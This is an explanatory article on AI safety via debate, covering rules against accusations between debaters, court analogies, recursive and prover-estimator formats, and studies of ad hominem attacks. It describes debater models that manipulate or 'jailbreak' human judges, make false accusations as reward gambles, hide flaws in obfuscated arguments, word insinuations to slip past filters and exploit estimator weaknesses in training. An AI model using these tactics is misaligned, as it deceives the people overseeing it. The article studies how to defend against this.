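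More thorough training would not correct this. The sketch requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing over strategies that would earn them much more reward. An author explained in the comments that these guarantees are meant to prevent collusion. A debater that deliberately keeps quiet about a flaw could earn more reward by pointing it out, and a good enough search would find that strategy. The same search would find false accusations if they earned more reward. According to the sketch, more exploration doesn't necessarily lead to better outcomes when the reward is wrong.

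Dai also took part in the 2025 discussion, where he worried that training would present judges with kinds of questions they had never considered, and that a debater might in effect jailbreak a human with an unusual input. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote both the sketch and the 2018 paper, broadly agreed. He described work on protocols that would report uncertainty when a debate took judges too far from questions people usually answer correctly. He conceded that such a protocol would not be competitive if the questions people most needed answered were too unfamiliar and the debaters could not find a way to build on familiar ones.

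Reporting uncertainty is safer than returning a verdict from a judge who may have been manipulated. But the developers would still have to decide how to score the debaters in those cases. If they call the debate a draw and give each side half the reward, a debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by making the judge's situation look abnormal, just as it would gain from an accusation with q set at one half.

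## Rules that ban or limit claims about the other debater

Cohen's 25% rule takes effect only after the judge has read the accusation. A developer could instead restrict what a debater may say about its opponent. The strictest rule would ban all meta-claims. Looser rules would ban only some of them, require support for them, or penalise those that fail. A separate model could enforce the bans and the support requirement by reading each message before the judge does.

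In the ice cube debate, Bob warns that "Alice will cite Archimedes to distract from the bubble". This is a useful test because Bob both predicts what Alice will say and makes a claim about her motive.

### What each rule does to Bob's warning

A total ban on claims about the other debater removes the whole warning. Bob can still argue that Archimedes' principle leaves out the escaping air, because that is a claim about physics, and Alice can answer it. But the ban also stops Alice from complaining that Bob never answered her question about what the cube weighs before and after melting, even though that complaint can be checked. She can only ask again and hope the judge notices that he hasn't answered.

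A ban on claims about the other debater's motives or nature removes "to distract from the bubble" from Bob's statement but leaves his prediction that "Alice will cite Archimedes". Alice can then point out the unanswered question, but Bob's prediction still comes true on her next turn, and the judge may give him credit for it.

Another rule would allow a meta-claim only if the debater quotes a passage and states the error in it, much as Cohen wanted the judge to make an accuser find the holes in the opponent's argument. Bob's warning would break this rule because he can't quote a sentence that Alice hasn't written yet. The rule prevents debaters from poisoning the well, however they word the attack. Bob can still dispute Alice's sentence about the weight once she writes it. A simple program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the transcript, but the judge has to decide whether they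 contain an error.

A penalty rule lets Bob make any accusation but reduces his reward if the accusation fails. Davidson's sampled investigations would apply such a rule to accusations of manipulation. In an ordinary debate, the developers have to define when an accusation fails. If it fails whenever the accuser hasn't proved it, Bob is penalized, since he offers no evidence about Alice's motive. If it fails only when the opponent disproves it, Bob may avoid the penalty, because Alice can show that she discussed the bubble but can't prove what she was trying to do.

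Irving and colleagues discuss a scoring change that could support such a penalty. In Go, a player who is behind may start a large fight that worsens their expected score but improves their chance of winning, because only the win counts. A losing debater has the same reason to gamble, and might do so by lying. They suggest that the judge could give one debater any score from −1 to 1 and the other the negative of that score, so that a gamble that lowers a debater's average score would no longer help them.

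They do not apply this to accusations, but a false accusation is often a gamble of this kind. Suppose Bob is heading for a score of −0.6. If he accuses Alice, the judge believes him one time in five and then gives him 0.2. When only the winner matters, the accusation raises his chance of winning from zero to 20%. With graded scores, it still raises his average to −0.44 if he stays at −0.6 when it fails. It lowers his average only if the judge scores him below −0.8 each time it fails. Graded scores therefore don't discourage such accusations unless judges take off enough points for failed ones.

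A filter, meaning a separate model that reads each message before the judge does, could delete Bob's warning or label it as an unsupported claim about the opponent. A label helps only if the judge then disregards the sentence. Deletion avoids that problem, but the judge can't notice when the filter deletes something by mistake. If the filter wrongly deletes 5% of legitimate objections, independently of each other, and Alice's case rests on ten of them, at least one is deleted in about 40% of debates.

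Filtering is easier than judging, because sorting sentences by topic doesn't require knowing what happens to the water. But the debaters' rewards now also depend on getting past the filter, so training will teach them to look for wording it misses.

### How courts limit attacks on honesty

Irving and colleagues recommend studying legal argument, in which experts explain technical details to judges and juries who lack that expertise. They think that understanding better when such arguments reach the truth would help people design AI debates. One difference they mention is that an AI debater can choose which answer to defend.

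Courts have separate rules for witnesses and lawyers. A debater acts like a witness when it reports a measurement the judge cannot see, and like a lawyer when it argues from what is already in the transcript.

Rule 608 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers evidence about a witness's character for truthfulness. The other side may attack it with testimony about her reputation for truthfulness or an opinion of her honesty. If the court allows it, a lawyer may also ask her about specific acts that bear on her truthfulness. Nobody may offer evidence that she is truthful until someone has attacked her truthfulness. According to the legal commentary *§ 22.07 Untruthful Character*, limiting the evidence to truthfulness is meant to keep it relevant and reduce surprise, confusion and wasted time.

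A similar rule in debate would stop Alice from opening by claiming to be the honest one. Without the rule, Bob would want to answer that claim, and the two could spend several turns arguing about her character before discussing ice.

Paragraph (e) of the American Bar Association's *Rule 3.4* (2019), a model rule of professional conduct, bars lawyers at trial from stating a personal opinion on a witness's credibility, or claiming personal knowledge of disputed facts except when testifying. It also bars them from alluding to anything that they do not reasonably believe is relevant, or that admissible evidence will not support.

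The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Young* (1985) concerns a trial in which both sides broke such rules. Billy Young's company had sold about 117,000 barrels of fuel oil to a refinery under certificates that called it crude oil. His lawyer told the jury that the prosecution had made statements "to poison your minds unfairly", and that nobody at the prosecutors' table believed Young had intended fraud. The prosecutor did not object, but replied that he had been sitting at that table and did believe Young had intended fraud. He also suggested that jurors who acquitted Young would not be doing their job.

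The jury convicted Young of mail fraud and making false statements. An appeals court ordered a new trial because of the prosecutor's remarks, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that both lawyers had argued improperly, but Young's lawyer had not objected at the time, and the majority did not think the remarks had made the trial unfair.

Young's lawyer could have argued that the testimony did not show an intent to defraud, without guessing at what the prosecutors believed. An older professional code that the Court quotes bans personal opinions about credibility but lets a lawyer argue for any conclusion "on his analysis of the evidence". This distinction is close to the one between bare and substantiated accusations.

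The government argued that an instruction to disregard the attack would not have answered the charge of hypocrisy. The Court still thought the prosecutor should have objected and asked the trial judge to correct the defence lawyer promptly. At the very least, the judge could have spoken to the lawyers out of the jury's hearing. The Court did not want appeal courts to have to decide which of two improper arguments was less improper.

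But the majority also considered that the defence had provoked the prosecutor. Justice Brennan, writing for three of the nine justices, objected to excusing a reply on that ground. He cited a commentator's warning that a prosecutor might then watch for the defence's mistakes and exploit them instead of objecting. Training could teach a debater the same tactic. If Alice may accuse Bob freely once he has accused her, she gains by provoking him. A debate rule could avoid this by letting Alice object to Bob's accusation, while still penalising her if she responds with an unsupported accusation of her own.

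The justices also disagreed about how the remarks had affected the jury, which had acquitted Young of one charge, interstate transportation of stolen property. The majority took the acquittal as a sign that the jurors had judged the evidence for themselves. Brennan thought it could just as well mean that the case was close and the verdict a compromise, in which case the remarks might have mattered. A single trial can't show whether a remark changed the verdict, but developers can test this in AI debate by showing one group of judges a debate with the remark and another group the same debate without it, and comparing the verdicts.

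### Insinuation

Bob can get around a ban on claims about motive by asking, "Why does Alice keep returning to Archimedes when the question is about a bubble?" He hasn't stated a motive, but the judge will understand that he is implying one. Brennan quotes a 1935 decision in which the court wrote that a prosecutor's insinuations are "apt to carry much weight against the accused when they should properly carry none".

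The American Bar Association's rule covers some insinuations because it forbids lawyers to "allude" to irrelevant matters as well as to assert them. The North Carolina State Bar goes further and bans irrelevant questions intended to degrade a witness. But a judge of an AI debate would find it hard to tell what a debater intended by a question.

A better test is whether the argument loses anything when the filter deletes the sentence. Bob's argument about the water loses nothing without his question about Archimedes, but it loses a step without "the air takes up room below the waterline". The filter can check this without guessing at Bob's intentions.

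Bob can respond by putting the insinuation inside a step his argument needs: "Archimedes' principle, which Alice would rather discuss than the air, ignores the bubble." The filter would then have to rewrite the sentence, and a model that rewrites arguments may change what they claim. Judges will therefore see some insinuations under any rule, but Bob has less room for them if he must attach each one to an argument that Alice can refute.

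### True warnings that a ban would remove

A total ban would forbid the warning that Irving and colleagues rely on when one debater attempts a mind hack. The best defence of strict rules is that a debater can restate many true warnings as claims about the text. Bob may not say that Alice is manipulating the judge, but he may quote her compliment about the judge's instincts and point out that it gives no reason to think the water level stays the same. Likewise, the critic of the drug-trial summary may explain how each of the four omissions makes the drug look better and leave the judge to draw a conclusion about the author.

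This doesn't work when quoting the passage would be dangerous, or when the evidence is in the opponent's activations. For these cases, developers could adapt the court practice of discussing some matters out of the jury's hearing. Bob would send his warning to an overseer who has no say in the verdict, and the judge would not learn of it unless the overseer found something. Federal courts use a similar procedure for evidence about an alleged victim's sexual history. They hear the parties in private before admitting it, and normally keep the record of the hearing sealed.

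If the overseer finds no hack, Alice's messages reach the judge and Bob gains nothing from his warning. If there is a hack, the overseer takes the risk of reading it instead of the judge. The overseer may also be unable to tell whether there is a hack. Stopping the debate would then raise the same problem as the 25% rule, because somebody would have to divide the reward without knowing whether Bob's accusation was true.

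### Accusers who cannot prove their case

A penalty for failed accusations can also deter an honest debater who has noticed real manipulation but may not be able to prove it. Suppose the accuser gains one point if the judge upholds the accusation and loses L points if it fails. Accusing then raises the debater's expected score only if the chance of success is above L/(1 + L).

If honest accusers succeed 30% of the time and dishonest ones 10%, any penalty between about 0.11 and 0.43 points deters the dishonest without deterring the honest. A penalty of one point deters both. If false accusations succeed more often than true ones, no penalty can deter only the false ones. Developers would need to know these success rates to choose L, and the rates will differ from case to case. A penalty that suits the average case may deter honest debaters when the manipulation is subtle and the judge most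 needs their help.

As a partial solution, the judge could reward accusations that the accuser proves, penalise those that the opponent disproves, and ignore those that are neither proven nor disproven. Lawyers in Ohio have some freedom to raise unproven claims, because *Ohio R. Prof'l. Cond. 3.4* lets them allude to a matter if they believe in good faith that supporting evidence may exist.

A debater's good faith is hard to check, and a losing debater would prefer accusations that nobody can disprove, such as Bob's claim that Alice wants to distract the judge. The requirement to quote a passage and state an error makes such accusations harder to make, because it gives the opponent something to disprove.

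The accuser could also say how sure it is. Irving and colleagues suggest this for arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence. The debaters would state their confidence in each point, and an opponent could attack a weak point only if the other side had overstated its confidence. Bob could then say there was a 30% chance that a passage was misleading without claiming to have proved it. One case can't show whether 30% was too high, so developers would have to investigate many of his accusations and check whether about three in ten of those he rated at 30% were true.

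### Accusations about accusations

Suppose Bob quotes Alice's statement that melting leaves the weight unchanged, and objects that she has ignored the air. Alice says he cut the quotation just before she mentioned the air. Bob replies that she mentioned it vaguely so that she could use it as a defense later. Alice calls that an unsupported accusation. The judge now has to rule on several charges, none of which establishes what happens to the water.

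The challenges in the prime-counting debate narrow the dispute to something the judge can test, but accusations need not. The judge can settle Alice's complaint about the quotation by reading her full sentence, while Bob's complaint that she is hiding behind it does not help the judge find anything to check.

One safeguard is to hold the accuser to the error it named first. Irving and colleagues describe a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims that a particular lemma is the first mistake. If Bob successfully defends that lemma, she can't move on to another, because she has already said where the first mistake is. A similar rule could make Bob choose one sentence of Alice's to challenge and reject his accusation if she successfully defends it.

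Developers can also set a fixed limit on the number of replies to an accusation. For example, Bob makes his accusation, Alice answers once, and the judge rules. If the judge still can't tell who is right, the accusation has no effect on the verdict. If each debater can make one accusation, these disputes take up at most four statements, leaving sixteen of a twenty-statement debate for arguing about the ice cube.

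Rule 608 sets a comparable limit. A lawyer may be able to ask a witness whether she lied on an old job application, but if she denies it, the lawyer generally can't call her former employer just to prove that she is dishonest. Some false denials will stand, but the trial does not turn into a dispute about the job application. According to a committee note in *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the absolute bar on outside evidence applies only when its sole purpose is to prove the witness's character for truthfulness. A depth limit in debate needs a similar exception. If Alice and Bob dispute a sentence about the cube's weight, they should be free to keep arguing about the weight, because the answer depends on it.

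The limit can also keep Bob from establishing a true accusation that needs more steps. Alice may answer with a lie that he has no turn left to expose, but if he gets one more turn, he could lie and she would have no turn left to answer. Irving and colleagues face a similar problem with questions that a short debate can't resolve, and they suggest rewarding a debater who admits this and successfully argues for it. The rules could let Bob argue that his accusation needs more steps than the limit permits. If he succeeds, he should escape the penalty for a failed accusation. But he should earn no reward, and the judge should not hold the accusation against Alice, because otherwise a losing debater would have a reason to make every accusation too complicated to settle.

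## Formats that decide the debate on one narrow claim

Developers can change the question the judge decides instead of policing what Bob says about Alice. If the verdict depends on one short claim about floating ice, Bob has little to gain from talking about Alice. On this view, a format that keeps narrowing the dispute needs no rule against attacks on the opponent, because it makes most of them irrelevant.

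After free-text debate failed, Barnes and colleagues designed a format that decides the debate on one narrow claim. In their early debates, people took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. The dishonest debater often steered the exchange away from the weak part of the argument, and judges lost track of which questions and objections the debaters had answered. In many debates, both people ended up restating their best points. Smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate still got unreliable results. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

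It also mattered who framed the problem. A dishonest debater could break it down in a misleading way and then make only true claims within that framework. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking such a framework than when they made their own argument. The team therefore wanted both sides to build a case and attack the other's, and to do so at the same time.

### The 2020 rules

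Each round starts with a claim that one debater defends and an objection that the other defends. Both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four supporting claims. The argument, including the statement it supports, must fit in 250 characters. Each debater may then object to the other's argument, again simultaneously and within 250 characters. An objection can target a single claim or the argument's overall structure.

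A debater who receives an objection either concedes it or challenges it. In a step called recursion, the next round is about one challenged objection, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate. Barnes and colleagues had not settled who should choose the objection, so they cautiously let the dishonest debater choose.

The debate ends after a fixed number of rounds or when no challenged objection remains. The judge receives the text of every round but rules on the last one, using the earlier rounds mainly to understand what its words mean. The judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached or without it.

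The judge is told that exactly one player is trying to be truthful, and to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. The judge can therefore accept any claim that both debaters agree on. A debater should lose if there is compelling evidence that they have lied or misled. If the debate stops early because the debaters have conceded every objection, the judge also assumes that nobody had a good objection to the remaining claims.

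During training, both debaters may be lying. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty is still the best strategy if the judge prefers it to each dishonest strategy more than half the time, regardless of how the judge decides debates between two liars. They concede that learning to be honest could be difficult, because a judge who only recognises complete honesty may not reward a liar for lying less.

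A bare accusation still tells the judge nothing new, but a convincing one becomes decisive, because a single proven deception is enough to lose.

### Questioning a copy of the opponent

Shifts of meaning, like the one over "the iceberg", were a more serious problem in recursive debates, because a debater could pick whichever meaning suited the step under attack. An honest debater might warn that "my opponent will change its story", but the judge couldn't check this in advance.

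Cross-examination lets the honest debater find out what the opponent meant by an earlier statement before arguing against it. The debater puts a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing that statement. The copy has no record of which step was attacked later, so it can't choose the meaning that best avoids the attack. The debater can then quote the answer in its own argument. The judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes, so the questioning takes up little of the judge's time.

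Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with the false claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. The dishonest debater says that two of the five are "between 5 and 10", which leaves three up to 5. If "between" includes 5, both counts are right, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the only prime in the range is 7, so the count of two is false. The copy has to choose a meaning without knowing which mistake the honest debater will attack. In the example it excludes 5, so the honest debater disputes the count of two. If it had included 5, the honest debater would have objected to adding the two counts.

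If copies of the opponent give different answers, the honest debater can quote both to support its accusation that the opponent changes its story, and the judge can compare them. In the complexity analogy, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

A dishonest debater can also exploit the rule that lets a debater ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. If an honest debater's copies answer carelessly 5% of the time, the chance of at least one careless answer in ten is about 40%. The dishonest debater could present that answer as a contradiction. Showing the judge all ten answers would make this harder.

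People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues sketched an untested substitute that uses teams of two. Suppose Alice suspects that Bob has changed his story. Bob's partner, who has been out of the room, reads the debate up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner sees both answers and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins the debate. A commenter pointed out that a random guess is right half the time, so any team with less than a 50% chance of winning should make the accusation even if it suspects nothing.

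With AI debaters, the quoted answers replace the guess. Barnes and colleagues still suspected that the game had no equilibrium, because a debater has to coordinate with some copies of itself while staying unpredictable to another copy.

### The ice cube debate, round by round

Alice and Bob write their first arguments at the same time. Alice argues from Archimedes' principle in three short claims. Bob also makes three: the bubble takes up room below the waterline, the air escapes when the ice melts, and water drops into the gap.

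If Bob adds "Alice will cite Archimedes to distract from the bubble", the sentence uses 55 of his 250 characters and his last available claim. The judge also receives it together with Alice's argument instead of before it.

Alice objects to Bob's claim about the space below the waterline, because the bubble only makes the cube float higher. Bob challenges her objection, because his case fails if he concedes it. If the next round is about her objection, Alice supports it with the weight of the ice, which is the same with or without the bubble. Bob has to explain how a bubble that adds almost no weight could push aside more water, and a remark about Alice's motives would not help him. The judge can still see his warning in the text of the first round, but has been told to rule on the last round.

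The warning can come up again if Alice answers it. If she objects to it as well and Bob challenges her objection, Bob chooses the topic of the next round under the cautious test rule, and he would rather argue about distraction than about buoyancy. If Alice says nothing and the debate stops there, the judge may assume that she had no good objection to the warning.

Bob can also object to the structure of Alice's argument by writing that her claims are all about weight and that she chose them to hide the bubble. The format needs to allow objections to structure, because a dishonest debater can mislead with true claims. If Alice challenges the objection, Bob has to support it in the next round. He can try to show that an argument from weight leaves out something important about the air. Whether it does is unaffected by her reasons for choosing it.

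A later version gives Bob more room to accuse Alice of evasion. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) made the debate about which of two answers is better, because people can argue endlessly over whether a claim is strictly "true". It also added a question to every round about which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in that round. The question was meant to help an honest debater whose opponent made only true claims with a misleading overall implication. But Bob could also use it to argue that his answer is better because Alice avoids the bubble. He would still have to show that she avoids it, though a judge might take her supposed evasiveness as a reason to distrust her answer.

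Barnes and Christiano also made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the subject of the next round. If both are willing, one is selected at random, and if neither is, the debate ends. They introduced this rule to stop a dishonest debater from returning to the same question forever. Bob would also lose part of his score under this rule for moving the dispute to Alice's conduct.

A small penalty for each accusation won't always deter Bob. Barnes and colleagues noted that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to raise any objection with a better chance of success. If judges uphold an accusation 15% of the time, making it raises Bob's chance of winning by five percentage points, so the penalty has to outweigh that gain.

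Barnes and Christiano changed how they score stated probabilities for a similar reason. If the right figure is 98% and Bob says 99.99%, his figure looks better than the right one 98 times out of 100. Their scoring rule penalises him so heavily the other two times that he loses on average. The same rule would discourage him from overstating how sure he is that one of Alice's passages is misleading.

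### Tricks that an honest debater cannot locate

Recursion helps an honest debater who knows where to object. Beth Barnes found a case where she couldn't tell where to object, while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes squirting water. She believed that without friction both pipes must squirt equally far, or someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

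Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step is at fault. They also describe how to construct one. Suppose Bob wants to defend a false statement F against Alice. He picks another statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. One of these claims must be wrong, but Alice can't tell which unless she knows whether A is true. Bob then splits each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, only one of them false. If Alice has to guess at each step, she reaches the false one about once in a thousand debates.

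The honest debater in this position may be unable to prove a true accusation. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a large number that is hard to factor. The honest debater says it has prime factors and cites a reliable test, with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of those claims is false, but saying which would require factoring the number. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof of the test must also contain a mistake somewhere.

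Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because the two arguments look so different. But as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all their physics questions that looked no different from honest ones. Spot checks don't help much either, because a judge who checks a few steps of an obfuscated argument will almost always find them correct, just as in the honest one.

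A rule that requires Alice to quote the error would prevent her from giving her true warning. But if the judge accepts the warning without a quotation, Bob can make the same accusation against any long honest argument.

One commenter suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this kind. One of the researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but thought the accusation might be hard to justify to a judge. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy without being able to explain why, and the judge would have to take that person's word.

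### Putting numbers on a suspicion

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format in which the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw in the opponent's argument. One debater, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim, and each combination of them, is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and breaks it down further. In the last round, the judge rules on one small claim.

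The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and the estimator loses the same number of points. Before the last round, the scoring compares the estimator's estimate for a claim with what its new estimates for the subclaims imply. In the last round, the scoring compares the estimate with the judge's ruling.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims that must all be true, but one is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator can say that each is 90% likely to be true, but that they can't all be. Whichever the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more subclaims, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw, and the estimator, having in effect warned that there is a mistake somewhere, can win without locating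 it.

An estimator loses points for unfounded suspicion. If Bob is the estimator and gives only a 30% chance that melting leaves the ice's weight unchanged, Alice can say that his figure is too low. If the claim about the ice reaches the last round and the judge confirms it, she gains 0.7 points from him.

This protection requires stability, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so an error of one percentage point about each study can shift the conclusion by at most four points. In a chain of ten steps that all have to hold, the same error about each step can shift the conclusion by ten points. A 10% doubt about each step may be enough to reject the whole argument, even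 if every step is true.

The format is safe without stability, because the honest estimator can still beat false arguments. But it needs stability to be useful, because otherwise an honest prover may lose too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computer-checked proofs might handle mathematical claims, which often depend on every step, leaving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

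The honest prover must also be able to answer its own subclaims correctly, and the estimator must know roughly what the prover knows. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving says this second requirement would fail if the prover were a stronger or very different model. The estimator's computation grows quickly with the number of subclaims. The bound in the proof includes a factor of about 4,000 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each round can have only a few subclaims.

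The guarantee concerns average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. Systematic mistakes by judges are another problem. A commenter asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. The prover could choose subclaims that exploited this, and Irving agreed that such biases were a big issue. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that was caused by the original definition of stability.

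Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change people's views about obfuscated arguments. She wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. A judge can stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The harder problem is to accept honest arguments that are long and fragile. An honest prover with such an argument can complain that the estimator is doubting everything without good reason, but in this format the complaint may earn too little to keep the argument from being rejected.

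*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained both the prover and the estimator on questions about long reading passages, starting from a language model with one billion parameters. Guan and Hou report that the debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour, and that the method did not produce truthful reasoning. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training, and say that model size alone doesn't explain it. But results from such a small model are weak evidence about larger ones. They also trained the estimator directly on the correctness of its probabilities, whereas in the theory the estimator gains what the prover loses.

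### Saving the strongest attack for the last turn

In formats where debaters take turns, the last speaker can make an accusation that nobody can answer. American policy debate, a school and college contest between teams of two, has rules against this. In research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, critic models held back their most valuable criticism until the final turn. After that research, *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) recommended trying the policy debate rules with AI.

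Each policy debater gives a constructive speech of eight or nine minutes, takes three minutes of questions from an opponent, and later gives a shorter rebuttal. Debaters may introduce new arguments only in the constructive speeches. If Bob waited until his rebuttal to accuse Alice of hiding the bubble, the judge would know to ignore the accusation. The speaking order flips for the rebuttals, so the side that has to prove its case speaks both first and last.

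But if Alice doesn't mislead the judge until her last speech, a strict ban on new arguments would stop Bob from pointing it out. Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater who works on AI debate, suggests an exception in the comments. Debaters would have to make each argument in their first speech or in direct response to something new, and developers would train or prompt the judge to enforce this. The exception is hard to apply to accusations because they often concern what the opponent has just done. Bob could describe almost any sentence in Alice's last speech as a new evasion.

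Elasky also suggests having both debaters write at the same time, as in the 2020 rules, so that neither can tailor a closing speech to the other's. Both could still save an attack for the end, so he would combine this with the limit on new arguments. In a format with recursion, Alice could instead give up points for another round. If an unanswered accusation would lower her expected score by 20 points and a reply would restore it, giving up 5 points to reply would leave her 15 points better off than staying silent.

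David Africa, another former competitor, replied that human debate teaches more about how AI debate may fail than about how to make it work. Debaters learn to speak very fast or misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward these habits. He thought extra roles and rules would make the game harder to analyse and might weaken the benefit of self-play. AI debaters tend to agree too readily with each other, but Africa warned that training them to argue aggressively could encourage judge hacking and give them bad tendencies outside the debate.

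## Training judges to discount unsupported accusations

Debaters learn to do whatever their judges reward. If judges gave no weight to unsupported accusations, a losing debater would have no reason to make them, and developers could do without bans or special formats. But attacks on a speaker influence people, so judges would have to learn to discount them.

### Attacks on scientists

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), Ralph Barnes, Heather Johnston and colleagues compared attacks on a scientist with attacks on the scientist's evidence. They tested 439 college students, then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from across the United States. Everyone read twelve scientific claims, each attributed to a named researcher. One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The claims were fictional or obscure, so that readers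 would have no firm views about them.

Each person saw six claims alone and six followed by an attack, mixed with other items that hid the study's purpose. They rated every claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". The table shows how much support fell on average after each attack, compared with the same claims alone.

| Attack on the researcher or the study | Students | Adults |
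|---|---|---|
| The study had no control group (or a similar flaw) | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| He fabricated data in this research | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| He fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The manufacturer has paid him as a consultant | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| His university has very low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Others in his field think he is sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The first four attacks had moderate effects, between 0.39 and 0.65 standard deviations, and did not differ reliably from one another. The last two had no reliable effect. These results did not support the predictions of Ralph Barnes and colleagues that criticism of the evidence would do more damage than a purely personal attack, and that criticism of both would do the most. They suggest that a single serious attack may leave little trust for another to remove. If debate judges respond the same way, a debater with a good objection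 gains little by adding an accusation, but a debater with no objection may gain as much by making an accusation as by raising a good objection.

Telling judges to consider only the argument may not stop personal attacks from influencing them. Participants in the experiment were told to rate the truth of the claim and not their attitude to the researcher, yet the personal attacks still lowered their ratings. Courts similarly tell jurors to disregard certain remarks. In the Young case, the government doubted that such an instruction would have undone the effect of the defence lawyer's attack.

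The readers may have been reasonable. They couldn't see the foot powder study, so they had to take the researcher's word for its results, and a payment from the manufacturer is a reason to be careful. The attacks also included specific facts, and the two about fabricated data cited an ethics committee's investigators. Nobody answered the attacks, whereas in a debate Alice could reply.

The closest remark to a bare accusation was that others in the field think the man is sloppy. It barely changed anyone's mind, so people may already discount vague criticism of someone's competence. But Bob usually attacks motive, and the experiment included no vague attack on motive, such as "he wants to mislead you", so we can't tell from it whether people discount those too.

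### Warnings in advance

These attacks all came after the claim, whereas a debater who poisons the well attacks before the opponent speaks. An experiment by Clayton and colleagues (2020) is closer in timing. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reports that the experiment's general warning about misleading information on social media lowered people's belief in true headlines as well as false ones. The warning named no speaker, so the result is only indirect evidence about accusations in a debate.

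Psychologists have tried to make advance warnings more precise through inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened form of a misleading message so that they can resist the full version later. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, divides an inoculation into a forewarning, which tells people that someone may try to manipulate them by saying X, and a refutation, which explains why X is false.

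Bob's claim that "Alice will cite Archimedes to distract from the bubble" is a forewarning without a refutation. If he added his reason for thinking that Archimedes' principle doesn't apply, the judge could check it and find that he was wrong. So a judge who has learned to trust forewarnings in general will be easier for Bob to mislead. Judges need to know how debaters mislead people, including with false accusations.

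Some inoculations teach techniques in this way and don't address individual claims. The best known is *Bad News*, a free browser game in which players try to win followers by spreading misinformation. It rewards them for using six techniques, including discrediting opponents. Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, tested the game in a randomised experiment with 198 people and reported an effect of 0.60 standard deviations on how reliable players found misleading headlines.

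### Telling messages apart

People may rate misleading headlines as less reliable because they have become better at recognising them, or because they now trust all headlines less. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by measuring both discrimination, which is how well someone tells one kind of message from another, and response bias, which is how readily they give one answer whatever the message. The OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, notes that the theory also applies to deciding whether a defendant is guilty.

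Suppose a judge reads 100 manipulative messages and 100 honest ones. Before training, the judge labels 60 of the manipulative messages and 20 of the honest ones as manipulative. After training, those figures are 80 and 40. A test that used only manipulative messages would show accuracy rising from 60% to 80%. But the judge also mislabels twice as many honest messages as before, and its total is still 140 correct answers out of 200.

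The usual measure of how well a judge tells manipulative messages from honest ones is d′, which equals z(H) − z(F). H is the share of manipulative messages the judge catches, and F is the share of honest messages it wrongly flags as manipulative. The function z converts each share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. Before training, H is 60% and F is 20%, so d′ is 0.25 − (−0.84), or 1.09. Afterwards, H is 80% and F is 40%, so d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), which is also 1.09. Training has made the judge more suspicious but no better at telling the two kinds of message apart. If it had raised H to 80% and left F at 20%, d′ would have risen to 1.68.

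Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used a version of this method that doesn't assume perceptions of true and false items follow normal curves with the same spread. They calculated both shares at every point of the rating scale and plotted them against each other. The area under the curve is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who never confuses true and false items.

### The dispute over inoculation games

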